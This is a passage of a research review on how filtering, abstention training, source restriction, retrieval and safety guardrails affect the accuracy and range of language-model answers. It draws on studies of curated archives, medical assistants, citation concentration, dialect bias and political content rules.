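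Training can also teach a model to abstain. "I don't know" doesn't contradict any document, so it receives the full all-or-nothing reward. After this training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test of short factual answers. Wrong answers fell from 71 to 27 per 100 questions, while correct ones fell only from about 20 to 18. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test that requires substantial factual knowledge, wrong answers fell from 50 to 28 per 100 questions and correct ones from about 49 to 44.

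When Chen, Asai and colleagues told the trained model to make its best guess, its accuracy on both tests was at least as high as before training. The model hadn't lost the answers it left out, so a user could still get them by asking for its best guess.

### Which claims disappear first

Like sharpening, a filter that scores claims by repetition tends to delete those the model rarely makes, whether or not they are true. A claim that appears in 20% of the model's answers will be missing from all five repeats about a third of the time, while one that appears in 90% will turn up in at least four of the five 92% of the time.

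Cherian and colleagues found that the guarantee is weaker for obscure subjects, which means that a shared threshold leaves too many errors in claims about them. A stricter threshold for those subjects would correct this, but only by deleting more claims, so equal reliability could mean less information about obscure subjects. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) can't show whether models are underconfident about obscure entities, because its test set leaves them out.

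The filter often removes specific claims, but it sometimes keeps them and removes broader ones. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth and his award nominations but kept his profession and his newspaper. In another, the filter cut a list of four people called John Estes to one, the blues guitarist. A third biography kept its subject's years of birth and death but lost the broader statement that he was a historian. The original answers contained many errors, so the examples don't show how often the filter deletes specific claims that are true. Some accuracy rewards also produce vague text, which is further evidence that specific claims are at risk.

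Filtering should be prone to removing claims about recent events when the score depends on documents older than the events, or on repeated answers from a model trained on little text about them. This is a prediction from how the scores work, and none of the experiments described here compares recent claims with older ones.

How a filter treats *hedged* claims depends on how the claims were labelled. Mohri and Hashimoto accepted subjective statements as factual, while Rehman and Yeh counted anything their checker found unverifiable as unsupported. The splitting step could also remove a hedge, turning "the drug may help some patients" into "the drug helps patients", which is more likely to fail a check. Here too, no one seems to have measured the effect directly.

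A proper test would label true claims as rare, specific, recent or hedged, and compare how often a filter deletes each kind. It should exclude false claims because specific claims are easier to get wrong. If false claims were included, a filter that deleted more specific claims might be removing errors, as intended, or useful details.

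## Restricting the sources a model may use

Claim-level filters delete doubtful statements after a model has written them. An operator can also choose which documents the model reads before it answers. This improves the model's source material but doesn't filter the answer itself.

### How a source restriction acts

Write $R(D\mid q)$ for the chance that the search tool supplies a set of documents $D$ for a question $q$, and $p(y\mid q,D)$ for the chance that the model then gives the answer $y$. The user gets that answer with probability

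$$P(y\mid q)=\sum_D R(D\mid q)\,p(y\mid q,D).$$

A source restriction changes only $R$, so the model can still misread an approved document or repeat a claim it learned from a blocked website during training.

Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, measured how much each document influences the answer. They gave open models eight papers on a machine-learning topic and asked for a research idea. They then removed one paper at a time, kept the text of the idea fixed, and calculated how much the model's probabilities for each next token changed.

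Each idea had four parts: a motivation, a central idea, an approach and a plan for testing it. In 79.3% of ideas, only one or two papers had the largest effect on these parts. Order also mattered, since whichever paper came first accounted for 22% to 35% of the total effect, depending on the model, even after the researchers shuffled the papers. If all eight had counted equally, each would have accounted for 12.5%. So even when a model can draw on thousands of approved documents, its answer may depend mostly on one or two of them and on the order in which the search tool lists them.

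### Three ways to limit the sources

Operators can limit a model's sources by giving it a *curated corpus* (a fixed collection of documents approved in advance), filtering web domains, or listing preferred sites in the prompt.

| Restriction | What the model can read | What can still go wrong at the source | If no approved source covers the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated corpus | Only documents that someone has approved | Documents go out of date | The model declines or answers from memory |
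| Domain filter | Any page on an approved site, including new pages | A good site can host weak pages | The model declines or answers from memory |
| Preferred sites in the prompt | Any page that the search tool finds | The model can ignore the list | The model uses other sites |

A domain filter takes little work to keep current, but it can't separate good and bad pages on the same site. The Icelandic news site Vísir, for example, publishes both its own reporting and opinion pieces by members of the public. Reviewers in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) flagged bad sources, and every Vísir page they called untrustworthy was one of these opinion pieces. A filter on the whole domain would either let the opinion pieces through or block the news as well.

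### A curated archive against the open web

The Icelandic study compared a curated corpus with open web search. The corpus came from Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The service was about to reopen before a referendum, planned for 29 August 2026, on whether Iceland should resume talks on joining the EU. Its archive held 742 answers that experts had written between 2011 and 2013, and the corpus included about 670 of them.

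A language model wrote 287 questions that covered the public debate. Google's Gemini models then answered each question twice, once from the archive and once from web search. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 262 of the archive answers and 187 of the web answers. They produced 551 evaluations, because some answers had more than one reviewer.

The reviewers marked each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, and the table shows four of them. The last two columns include only evaluations in which the reviewer decided that the answer addressed the question.

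| Criterion | Archive, all | Web, all | Archive, answered | Web, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 48.5% | 91.5% | – | – |
| Factually accurate | 71.0% | 80.7% | 89% | 85% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 85.4% | 78.9% | 92% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% | 87% | 72% |

Gemini answered questions far more often with web search than with the archive. Of the 179 questions for which reviewers saw both responses, it answered 82 only with web search and 8 only with the archive. Of the archive responses that did not answer the question, 87% included a statement that Evrópuvefur's material was insufficient. Gemini almost certainly learned a good deal about the EU in training, so these refusals suggest that it mostly kept to the documents.

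The archive's lower accuracy across all evaluations came mainly from these refusals, which tended to fail several criteria at once. Among answered questions, the difference in accuracy between the archive (89%) and the web (85%) was not statistically significant. The archive scored higher on source relevance (78% compared with 65%). But the two groups contain different questions, because the model answered from the archive only when the archive had something on the subject.

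Based on the answer rates and the accuracy of the answers, the archive produced roughly 43 accurate and 5 inaccurate answers per 100 evaluations, while web search produced 78 and 14. Assuming a refusal has no value, the archive is better only if an inaccurate answer does more than about four times as much harm as an accurate one does good. If both methods were 87% accurate, that threshold would be nearly seven times.

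The reviewers also flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers (65 of 187). Of the 110 flags, 87 were for untrustworthiness. The reviewers flagged about one web citation in ten, but the share of answers with a flag was higher because web answers cited nearly six sources on average.

In their comments, the reviewers most often objected that a page came from a partisan outlet or was an opinion piece, or that the model had cited a second-hand report when the original was available. A flag did not mean that a claim was false. Web answers with flagged sources did about as well as the others on answering the question, staying on topic and avoiding invented claims, but the reviewers were much less willing to publish them (47% compared with 81%). Checking only the text of an answer could therefore miss most problems with its sources.

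Several features of the study limit what it can show about curated corpora. The archive stopped in 2013, and many of the questions concerned the debate in 2026, so an up-to-date archive would probably have answered more of them. The reviewers could see whether an answer came from the archive or the web, which may have influenced their marks. They could flag an archive answer only for having an out-of-date source, so the 6% they flagged isn't comparable with the 35% for web answers. Only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, and agreement on whether an answer was publishable was weak.

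The study didn't measure range either. Reviewers judged each answer separately, and nobody asked the model the same question many times. Einarsson and colleagues point out that an answer can be one-sided even if each of its sources is acceptable, and they recommend a separate criterion for balance.

### A list of preferred sites in the prompt

The web answers had these problems even though the prompt listed trusted domains and told the model to prefer reputable sources and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. To measure the effect of this guidance, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro answer the 287 questions twice more, once with the section on choosing sources and once without it.

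The section raised the share of citations to listed sites from 12% to 21%. Citations to listed sites rose from about 160 to 250, while those to other sites fell from about 1,170 to 930. The experiment measured only whether the model followed the list. Nobody reviewed the pages it cited, and some of the other sites may have been good sources.

The experiment also revealed a larger effect, which the researchers hadn't planned to test. The system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in its 287 original web answers. In the experiment, it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The model, questions and search tool were the same, but the two runs were a few days apart and the experiment required citations in a structured format. One of these differences seems to have caused the change, so an operator who changes the output format may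 need to check the sources again.

Einarsson and colleagues did not test a hard domain filter, which by definition would have raised the share of citations to approved sites to 100%. Their study therefore can't show how many questions such a filter would have left unanswered.

### Medical assistants built on the literature

The best-known assistants that specialise in professional literature are in medicine. Many US physicians use OpenEvidence, which *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes as a language model trained on medical literature. Two studies from June 2026 compared it with leading general models and reached opposite conclusions.

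General models did better than the specialised assistants OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI in a study in *Nature Medicine*, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The study used 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 500 items from HealthBench, which compares answers with the views of expert clinicians.

| System | Exam questions correct | HealthBench score (out of 100) |
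|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

Twelve clinicians also rated the general models' answers to 100 real queries higher, without knowing which system had written each answer. Spichak reports that the journal's peer reviewers worried that the general models had seen the answers to the public test questions in training. The researchers added the real queries in response, and the objection doesn't apply to them.

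Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the reverse. They took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence and showed 149 physicians pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The general models could search the web. Each physician judged answers to questions in their own specialty without knowing which system wrote each answer.

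The main measure was the *win difference*, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, it was +24.7 points for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence's lead was largest for the quality of its sources, at +38.8 points. Physicians chose the answers they preferred, so these figures don't measure how many answers were correct. Half of the ratings took about two minutes or less, which left little time to look anything up.

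The two studies may conflict partly because they used different questions. Feng and colleagues note that the real queries in the *Nature Medicine* study came from a version of ChatGPT for organisations, while theirs came from OpenEvidence, and that physicians may ask the two tools different things. But the choice of questions can't explain everything, because Feng and colleagues' physicians also preferred OpenEvidence on a sample of HealthBench questions, with a win difference of 14.1 points for accuracy. The grading probably matters too, since a panel of three AI models marked the HealthBench answers in the *Nature Medicine* study, whereas Feng and colleagues' physicians compared pairs of answers.

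Each study has also attracted questions about conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence said that the *Nature Medicine* team had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and had not disclosed this. The lead researcher replied that the team had followed the journal's disclosure rules. OpenEvidence helped design the data collection for the study by Feng and colleagues, ran the survey and paid the physicians, though the authors don't work for the company. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation.

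OpenEvidence had mixed results in a third test. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored ten systems by the share of expected points in their answers, giving no credit for an answer with a dangerous error. OpenEvidence ranked seventh on standard clinical scenarios, which state the question and supply the necessary facts. It ranked first on real laboratory reports, where the system first has to work out what the problem is.

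| Type of task | Range of scores, all ten systems | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling medical guidelines | 0.975–0.997 | – |
| Standard clinical scenarios | 0.292–0.658 | 0.363 |
| Real laboratory reports | 0.182–0.447 | 0.447 |

All ten systems recalled the guidelines almost perfectly, but they were much worse at applying evidence to a patient. On the laboratory reports, they earned an average of 77% of the points for identifying the relevant facts but 17% of those for stating the right rule and naming a source for it. Access to good literature therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will find the part that applies. The materials were in Chinese, and Zhao and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about medical systems in general.

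All three tests compare whole products. OpenEvidence differs from the general models in its training, design and instructions as well as its sources, and the company doesn't publish the details. To isolate the effect of the sources, researchers could give one model the same questions twice, once with open web search and once with a filter that allows only journals.

The tests also show little about what the assistants leave out. TechTarget's report gives no answer rates, and Feng and colleagues measured only physicians' preferences. The physicians rated OpenEvidence's answers the most complete, but someone comparing two answers may not notice what both omit. None of the scores measures range, because each score is for a single answer.

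### Retrieval and the range of claims

Wright and colleagues did measure range, and their study was much larger. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, including public figures and historical events from 12 countries, and extracted 70 million claims from the answers. Each model answered with and without paragraphs from a web search.

Retrieval raised the effective number of claims per topic from about 940 to 1,600 on average, but ordinary search results were more varied still. The top 40 pages for a topic contained an effective 3,110 claims on average, 18.7% more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. This gap is a minimum, because the sample of search results was less complete than the samples from the models.

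The claims also became more varied between late 2022 and 2025 in every model family studied except Qwen. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 gained the most over their previous versions. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, so size doesn't explain the improvement. Wright and colleagues present the trend as evidence against the view that language models are steadily narrowing what people can learn from them.

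Retrieval widened the models' answers more when the search results were more varied, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 12 countries and the general topics. The researchers had searched from the United States, and US-related topics were among those that gained most. The correlation is a rough estimate because it is based on only 13 data points, but it suggests that a narrow set of sources would remove much of the gain.

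The language of the sources also matters. For eight countries, the researchers compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly better for five countries and the local-language articles significantly better for none. The models answered in English, so they might do better in other languages. Still, a corpus of English journals would do little to supply the missing local knowledge.

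These counts include false claims as well as true ones, so some of the extra variety in the search results probably consists of errors.

### Research ideas from the same papers

Giving a model documents can reduce the range of its answers for each set of documents but increase the range across all sets. Suppose a model with no documents gives three answers equally often. With one set of papers it gives A or B equally often, and with another it gives C or D equally often. The effective number of answers falls from three to two for each set, but rises to four across both sets if the model uses them equally often. If the operator approves only one set, the effective number stays at two.

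Wang and colleagues found this pattern in research ideas. For each of 15 machine-learning topics, they compared five ways of choosing papers for the model against giving it none. Each method supplied ten sets of eight papers, and the model wrote five ideas from each set.

Ideas based on the same set of papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas written without papers. When the researchers pooled ideas from all ten sets, four of the five methods of choosing papers gave 10.2% to 18.1% more variety than writing without papers. The fifth method, which followed chains of citations from one paper to the next, had the most similar sets and left variety almost unchanged (−0.8%).

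This could also help explain the large gain that Wright and colleagues found. They varied the order of the most relevant paragraphs, so different prompts could give the model different text. Their result is therefore more like the pooled ideas than the ideas from one fixed set.

The gain may be disappearing in newer models. Wang and colleagues compared four models from 2025 with their 2026 successors, using the same papers. They measured variety by the average distance between ideas, which is a weak measure by itself. Retrieval raised this distance by 0.015 in the older models and lowered it by 0.015 in the newer ones, mainly because the newer models' ideas were already more varied than the older models' when neither had any papers.

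The quality advantage of retrieval grew by about 0.25 points on a ten-point scale over the same period. Newer models' ideas scored lower than older models' ideas with or without retrieved papers, but the drop was smaller with them. An AI model gave these scores, which correlated only weakly (0.31) with those of three doctoral students on a sample of 20 ideas.

Choosing the most-cited papers gave the highest average quality of the five methods, but the differences were small and the best method varied by topic. An operator who wants a wide range of ideas would gain more from changing the papers between requests than from asking repeatedly about the same ones.

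### Credible sources and concentrated sources

A system can draw on credible sources and still rely on very few of them. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on questions from real conversations with chatbots. It took credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news and information sites, and used an automated fact-checker to score the answers from 0 to 1.

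The researchers report the number of different domains cited, $N$, and an evenness score, $J=H/\ln N$, where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution of citations across domains. The effective number of domains is therefore $e^H=N^J$. The table gives the results for factual questions.

| Model | Highly credible sources | Different domains | Effective number of domains | Factuality without search | Factuality with search |
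|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 802 | 330 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.1% | 5,844 | 2,370 | 0.878 | 0.852 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.2% | 4,950 | 2,240 | 0.867 | 0.916 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest share of credible sources and the narrowest range, with about a seventh as many effective domains as the others, but its answers were not the most accurate. Gemini had the lowest share of credible sources but the highest factuality score with search, and it was the only model that search improved significantly. These results show that a credibility rating is a poor substitute for checking the answers, though three models are too few to show that credible sources are unhelpful. The ratings also cover mainly Western sites, and a model that cites fewer pages per answer will naturally use fewer domains.

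Totals across many questions do not show how few sources one reader sees. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search systems with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. On average, an AI answer cited 4.3 pages from 3.4 domains, while a page of ordinary results linked to 10.3 pages from 7.3 domains.

Across all the queries, however, the AI systems spread their citations slightly more evenly. The researchers measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 when every domain appears equally often and close to 1 when a few domains dominate. All six AI systems scored lower than Google and Bing, though only Gemini and Grok differed significantly from both. About 37% of the domains appeared only in the AI systems' results. Individual readers therefore saw fewer sources, but readers as a group saw some that were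 missing from the first page of ordinary search results.

The AI systems' sources were no more credible overall than the search engines'. Most of the systems scored between Google and Bing, and Gemini scored lowest. Wikipedia made up 41% of Gemini's citations to rated sites, and 62% of Gemini's answers with such citations named only one rated site. Bing had the highest credibility score, mainly because 37% of its rated results came from two well-rated sites. This is a counterexample to Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that variety is important for credibility. Concentration can raise or lower average credibility, depending on which sites dominate. Gemini's low score also depends on the rating organisation's decision to place Wikipedia slightly below the middle of its scale.

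### Combining an archive with the web

An operator can combine a curated archive with the open web by having the model answer from the archive first and search the web only when the archive has too little material. In the Icelandic study, reviewers judged that about half of the archive answers addressed the question, so this approach could have roughly halved the number of answers that relied on unchecked pages.

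The system would need a way to recognise when the archive was insufficient. A statement in the answer that material was lacking is an imperfect signal, because it appeared in about 70% of archive answers, including some that reviewers accepted. If the system turned to the web whenever this statement appeared, it would do so more often than necessary.

Einarsson and colleagues suggest the simpler change of adding the archive to the list of preferred sites in the model's web search prompt. Reviewers had noticed several web answers that cited a weaker source when a good Evrópuvefur article existed. But the original list had only a small effect, so adding one more site might not make much difference. Einarsson and colleagues also propose having a second model check each cited page against explicit criteria before the user sees the answer, which would add to the cost of every query.

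They are more cautious about restricting a public service to approved sources. Whoever maintains the list decides what citizens can learn from the service, and people disagree about what makes a source trustworthy. They propose instead showing readers where each claim comes from, having independent experts label the sources, or letting users choose which sites the model may search.

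## Open and contested questions

Whether a narrower range of answers is a loss depends on the question. "What is the capital of Australia?" has one right answer, and a good model should give it every time. "Name a well-known physicist" has hundreds, so a model that always names Einstein is accurate but not much use to someone exploring the subject. Informed people disagree about whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, even when they accept the same facts, and no reference list can settle which answers are valid.

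### When variety makes answers worse

Jain and colleagues tested the effect of asking for variety without regard to the type of question. They gave 300 prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash and collected five answers to each. After a general request for different answers, the models gave about two different answers on average to questions with only one right answer, so at least one of the two had to be wrong.

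Their alternative has the model classify the prompt by type, then follow an instruction written for that type. The instruction for mathematics problems states that there is one correct answer and asks for a different way of reaching it. With these instructions, the models kept to one answer on factual questions and found two or three strategies for mathematics problems. When a question had many correct answers, almost all of the five answers were different, compared with two or three at a high temperature.

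The extra variety barely lowered quality scores when an AI judge scored each answer against a checklist written for that prompt. A general-purpose reward model, which applies the same standard to every kind of request, gave lower scores as the answers' vocabulary became more varied. Part of the apparent conflict between variety and quality may therefore come from the choice of scorer. AI judges produced both the checklist scores and the counts of different answers, and their verdicts on whether two answers differed matched human labels 79% of the time.

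Training on people's preferences can also make a model give only the majority's answer to a contested question. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the usual methods reward a model for putting all its probability on the majority's choice. If 60% of raters prefer an answer in favour of a congestion charge and 40% prefer one against it, the trained model may argue in favour every time.

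On a contested question, a model could argue one side in each answer and give each side a proportionate share of its answers. It would look varied to a researcher who collected many answers, but each reader would see only one side. A model that set out both positions in every answer would inform each reader better, but the usual measures of spread would rate it as narrower because its answers would be nearly identical. For contested questions, it makes more sense to count the positions within each answer.

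Presenting both sides of a question can also mislead. Until October 2026, a fair answer about the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have given reasons to believe it and reasons to doubt it. Now that a machine-checked proof has refuted it, giving both sides equal space would suggest the question is still open. The same applies to a medical treatment that good trials have shown to be useless. A model can still mention a refuted claim as long as it says the claim is false, which helps readers who have heard it elsewhere.

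The hypothesis also shows the risk of narrowing too early. A filter that removed doubts about it in 2025 would have removed the view that turned out to be right. Kirsten and colleagues cite research in the philosophy of science on how communities that converge too quickly can settle on an inferior theory. The case for leaving out the other side therefore requires evidence that has settled the question, not just a large majority of believers.

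### Physicists and proofs that models leave out

Kirsten and colleagues measured how much of the valid range a model covers when a question has many right answers. They asked ten models to name a well-known chemist, composer, computer scientist, physicist, poet or woman philosopher, or to write an article, biography, poem, quotation or story about one. Each model answered each of the 36 prompts 100 times.

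GPT-4o identified the person each answer was about, and the researchers looked the name up in Wikipedia's list for the profession. If the name wasn't there, GPT-4o judged whether the person was real and well known in that field. This step caught errors such as an answer that named Aristotle as a woman philosopher. The table shows how many of the listed people appeared at least once in the 6,000 answers for each profession.

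| Profession | People on the list | People named | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman philosopher | 316 | 77 | 24% |
| Chemist | 670 | 153 | 23% |
| Computer scientist | 708 | 125 | 18% |
| Physicist | 1,077 | 70 | 6% |
| Poet | 2,499 | 147 | 6% |
| Composer | 4,983 | 121 | 2% |

The 6% for physicists is the combined total for ten models and six kinds of request. Individual models covered a narrower range. For example, all 100 of Llama 4's articles on a well-known physicist were about Stephen Hawking.

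The coverage percentages depend heavily on the length of the lists. The models named more composers than women philosophers, but their coverage of composers was only about a tenth as high. Kirsten and colleagues argue that true coverage must be lower than measured, because Wikipedia leaves out some valid answers. But a list of almost 5,000 composers probably includes many who aren't well known, and a model is right to leave them out. The repetition in the models' answers is stronger evidence of narrowness than the coverage figures, because it doesn't depend on who is on the list.

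How people asked made a large difference. The next table compares ten answers obtained in four ways.

| Way of asking | Valid names per prompt, on average | Different names per model, all prompts | Different names, all models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same request ten times | 2.9 | 30–85 | 227 |
| A new request each time that rules out earlier names | 7.8 | 102–150 | 275 |
| Follow-up requests for a different person | 8.2 | 113–159 | 511 |
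| One request for ten answers | – | 90–126 | 345 |

For a single model, asking for someone else worked about as well as listing every name to avoid. Across all the models, asking for someone else produced almost twice as many names as the list did, because ruling out the famous names led different models to the same less famous ones. A reader can therefore get well beyond the standard examples with an ordinary follow-up question, but has to know to ask it.

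Over 100 rounds of ruling out names, Gemini 3 gave an average of 88 valid people per prompt. In ordinary use, it typically gave about 3% as many, so its narrow range comes mostly from how it chooses among the people it knows. The two small Qwen models reached only 26 and 31 and often invented people, so a lack of knowledge seems to matter more for them.

Kirsten and colleagues also asked each model to prove nine mathematical statements, ten times each. For the statement that there are infinitely many primes, the models whose results they show gave only Euclid's proof, although Wikipedia lists 12 proofs and a survey of the literature found at least 200. For Fermat's little theorem, Gemini models used induction and GPT models used a theorem of Euler's, so students with different assistants would learn different methods. The researchers told GPT-5 to sort the proofs by approach and ignore whether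 they were correct, so the counts describe the range of methods attempted.

Euclid's proof is short and clear, and someone who needs one proof loses nothing by getting it. Getting only that proof is a loss when a whole class asks the same question, or when a student wants techniques that carry over to other problems. Questions with more than one valid answer are common. Kirsten and colleagues had GPT-4o label 500 short questions from real ChatGPT conversations, and it judged that 75% were of this kind. That doesn't show how many of the users wanted more than one answer.

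### Positive reviews and similar programs

Researchers can judge the range of a model's answers against a list of valid answers or against the human writing from which models learn. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared models with human writers on two tasks, and found that the models' narrower range was mostly a loss in one and partly a gain in the other.

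For the first task, the researchers took 742 books with ten reader reviews each from Goodreads and had models write up to ten reviews of each book. A program marked every review as positive (1) or negative (0), and the researchers averaged the marks for each book. An average above 0.95 means in effect that every review of the book was positive.

| Reviewer | Books with an average above 0.95 |
|---|---|
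| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama-2, before post-training | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, Llama-2 fine-tuned on example conversations | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat, also trained on human preferences | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

Llama-2's answers were close to the human reviewers' in variety before post-training, so most of the narrowing in that family came later. This agrees with what Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3, where answers to value questions also lost much of their variety. Wu and colleagues blame preference training most, but Vicuna and Llama-2-chat were also trained on different data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training method.

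Asking for a review in the voice of a named person lowered the figure for Llama-2-chat to 58.1% but barely changed it for GPT-4, where it was 97.6%. Raising the temperature wasn't a practical remedy, because at 1.5, with no cutoff for rare tokens, only about half of Llama-2-chat's reviews were coherent enough to keep. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

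A positive review is not an error, and someone who asks for a single review might be happy with it. But a reader who wants to know why a book divided its audience will not learn that from 100 positive reviews.

The second task compared how people, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet solved 100 easy problems from a programming competition. The models' programs were more than twice as likely to be correct as the human ones, and they ran faster and used less memory. Narrowing the range of answers had removed slow and faulty programs, as a developer would want.

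In one comparison, Wu and colleagues used only correct solutions, 20 from each source per problem. The models' programs used a smaller range of algorithms than the human ones, and their structure was so similar that a plagiarism checker gave them very high scores, while the human solutions scored zero. This similarity hardly matters to a programmer who needs one working solution, but Wu and colleagues worry that when many companies use the same assistant, their programs can share the same security flaw.

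### When a filter removes more than its target

A filter can also reduce variety unintentionally. If harmful sentences often contain certain words, a filter will learn to flag them even in harmless sentences by or about the people who use those words most.

The formula for accuracy after filtering describes this loss too, with membership of a group in place of truth. Write $g$ for a group's share of the harmless texts, $s_g$ for the share of its harmless texts that pass, and $s_o$ for the same share among everyone else's. After filtering, the group's share $g'$ satisfies

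$$\frac{g'}{1-g'}=\frac{g}{1-g}\times\frac{s_g}{s_o}.$$

If 10% of harmless texts are in a minority dialect, and a filter passes 80% of those and 95% of the others, the dialect's share of the remaining harmless texts falls to 8.6%. A second filter with the same error rates, and errors independent of the first's, lowers it to 7.3%. Because the removed texts were all harmless, a report on how much harmful text the filters caught would not show this decline.

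Albert Xu and colleagues showed in 2021 that methods for making models less toxic also made them worse at handling minority dialects and text that mentions minority groups. Those models are now old, but newer studies have found related problems.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters that developers use to clean training data and three *guardrails*, models that block unsafe text while a system is in use. They ran all seven on sentences from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The table shows the share of sentences that each of four systems flagged, out of those flagged by at least one training filter.

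| System | Mentions men | Mentions women | Mentions cisgender people | Mentions transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words (training filter) | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama-Guard (Meta) | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

One sentence flagged in the audit came from a discussion of a film's most compelling characters, among them a lesbian and a drag queen. Another filter, a list of racist and misogynist slurs, flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people. The list has no words linked to transgender people, so a filter's effect on each group depends on which words it uses.

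These rates come only from sentences that a filter marked as suspicious, so they don't show how much text about each group filters remove overall. They also don't show how much of the difference is error. If more of the web's pornography mentions women than men, even an accurate filter for sexual content would flag sentences about women more often.

Two linguistics students checked the systems' decisions on 500 of the sentences, and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. This suggests that the systems remove many sentences needlessly, but the sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed. The percentages also don't show whether mistakes were more common for one group than for another.

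*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises research showing that quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American Language from training data, and that reward models are on average about four points less accurate on texts in that dialect. A developer who uses both the filters and a reward model would therefore select against the dialect twice.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models and found that all of them favoured Standard American English, even when the user wrote in African American English. Grammar triggered this preference more strongly than other features did. The test can't separate the effect of filtering the training data from the effect of the dialect being rare in that data to begin with. Steering the models by adjusting their activations reduced the preference more than prompting or fine-tuning did.

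### Rules with a political purpose

Losses of this kind are accidental, but a government can also require a model to avoid certain subjects or views. The effect on users depends on whether the model refuses to answer, leaves something out or says something false.

A model asked what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989 might decline to answer, say that nobody died, or describe the students' demands and the occupation of the square but leave out that soldiers killed protesters. A refusal lowers the answer rate, but the user can see it and look elsewhere, while a fact-checker can catch the false claim, which lowers accuracy. The omission affects neither measure because every sentence in the answer is true. Only claim recall would reveal it, and calculating that requires a list of what a complete answer should contain.

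China's rules for public AI services, in force since August 2023, require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". To measure the effect of such rules, a researcher should score refusals, omissions and falsehoods separately and include questions about other countries' politics, because some models avoid politics in general. Results can also depend on whether the test uses the company's app or a downloaded copy of the model. An app can add a filter that blocks answers the model would otherwise give. If an answer is missing because of how the model was trained, it will be missing from a downloaded copy too.

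The guardrail audit by Stranisci and colleagues gives a limited measure of political filtering. They used 257,210 sentences that no training filter had flagged. "Politically sensitive" was the second most common reason for flags from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, at 22.8%, while Meta's Llama-Guard mostly flagged sentences for intellectual property and privacy. Based on the reported totals, the political flags covered at most about 1% of the sentences. Stranisci and colleagues didn't test whether Chinese rules explain the category. All three guardrails, including the American one, also flagged a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of letting in foreigners to gain voters. One of the students objected that removing it would lose a political point of view, though a filter for accuracy might also remove it.

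In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas"; the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. Developers must also not build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts.

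Supporters of the order can point to a good example that it cites, an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. Jain and colleagues warn against this mistake of demanding variety when a question has a factual answer. Supporters can also argue that any buyer may specify what it wants, and that the order leaves companies free to sell other models to everyone else.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as neutral. The order uses one side's ideas as its example of dogma, and the government that enforces the rule has political interests. A company that fears losing a contract could steer its model away from anything officials might dislike, including true statements. Because maintaining separate models is expensive, it might give the public the same steered model. The order's disclosure provision is easier to defend, since users who can read an instruction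 can judge the steering for themselves.

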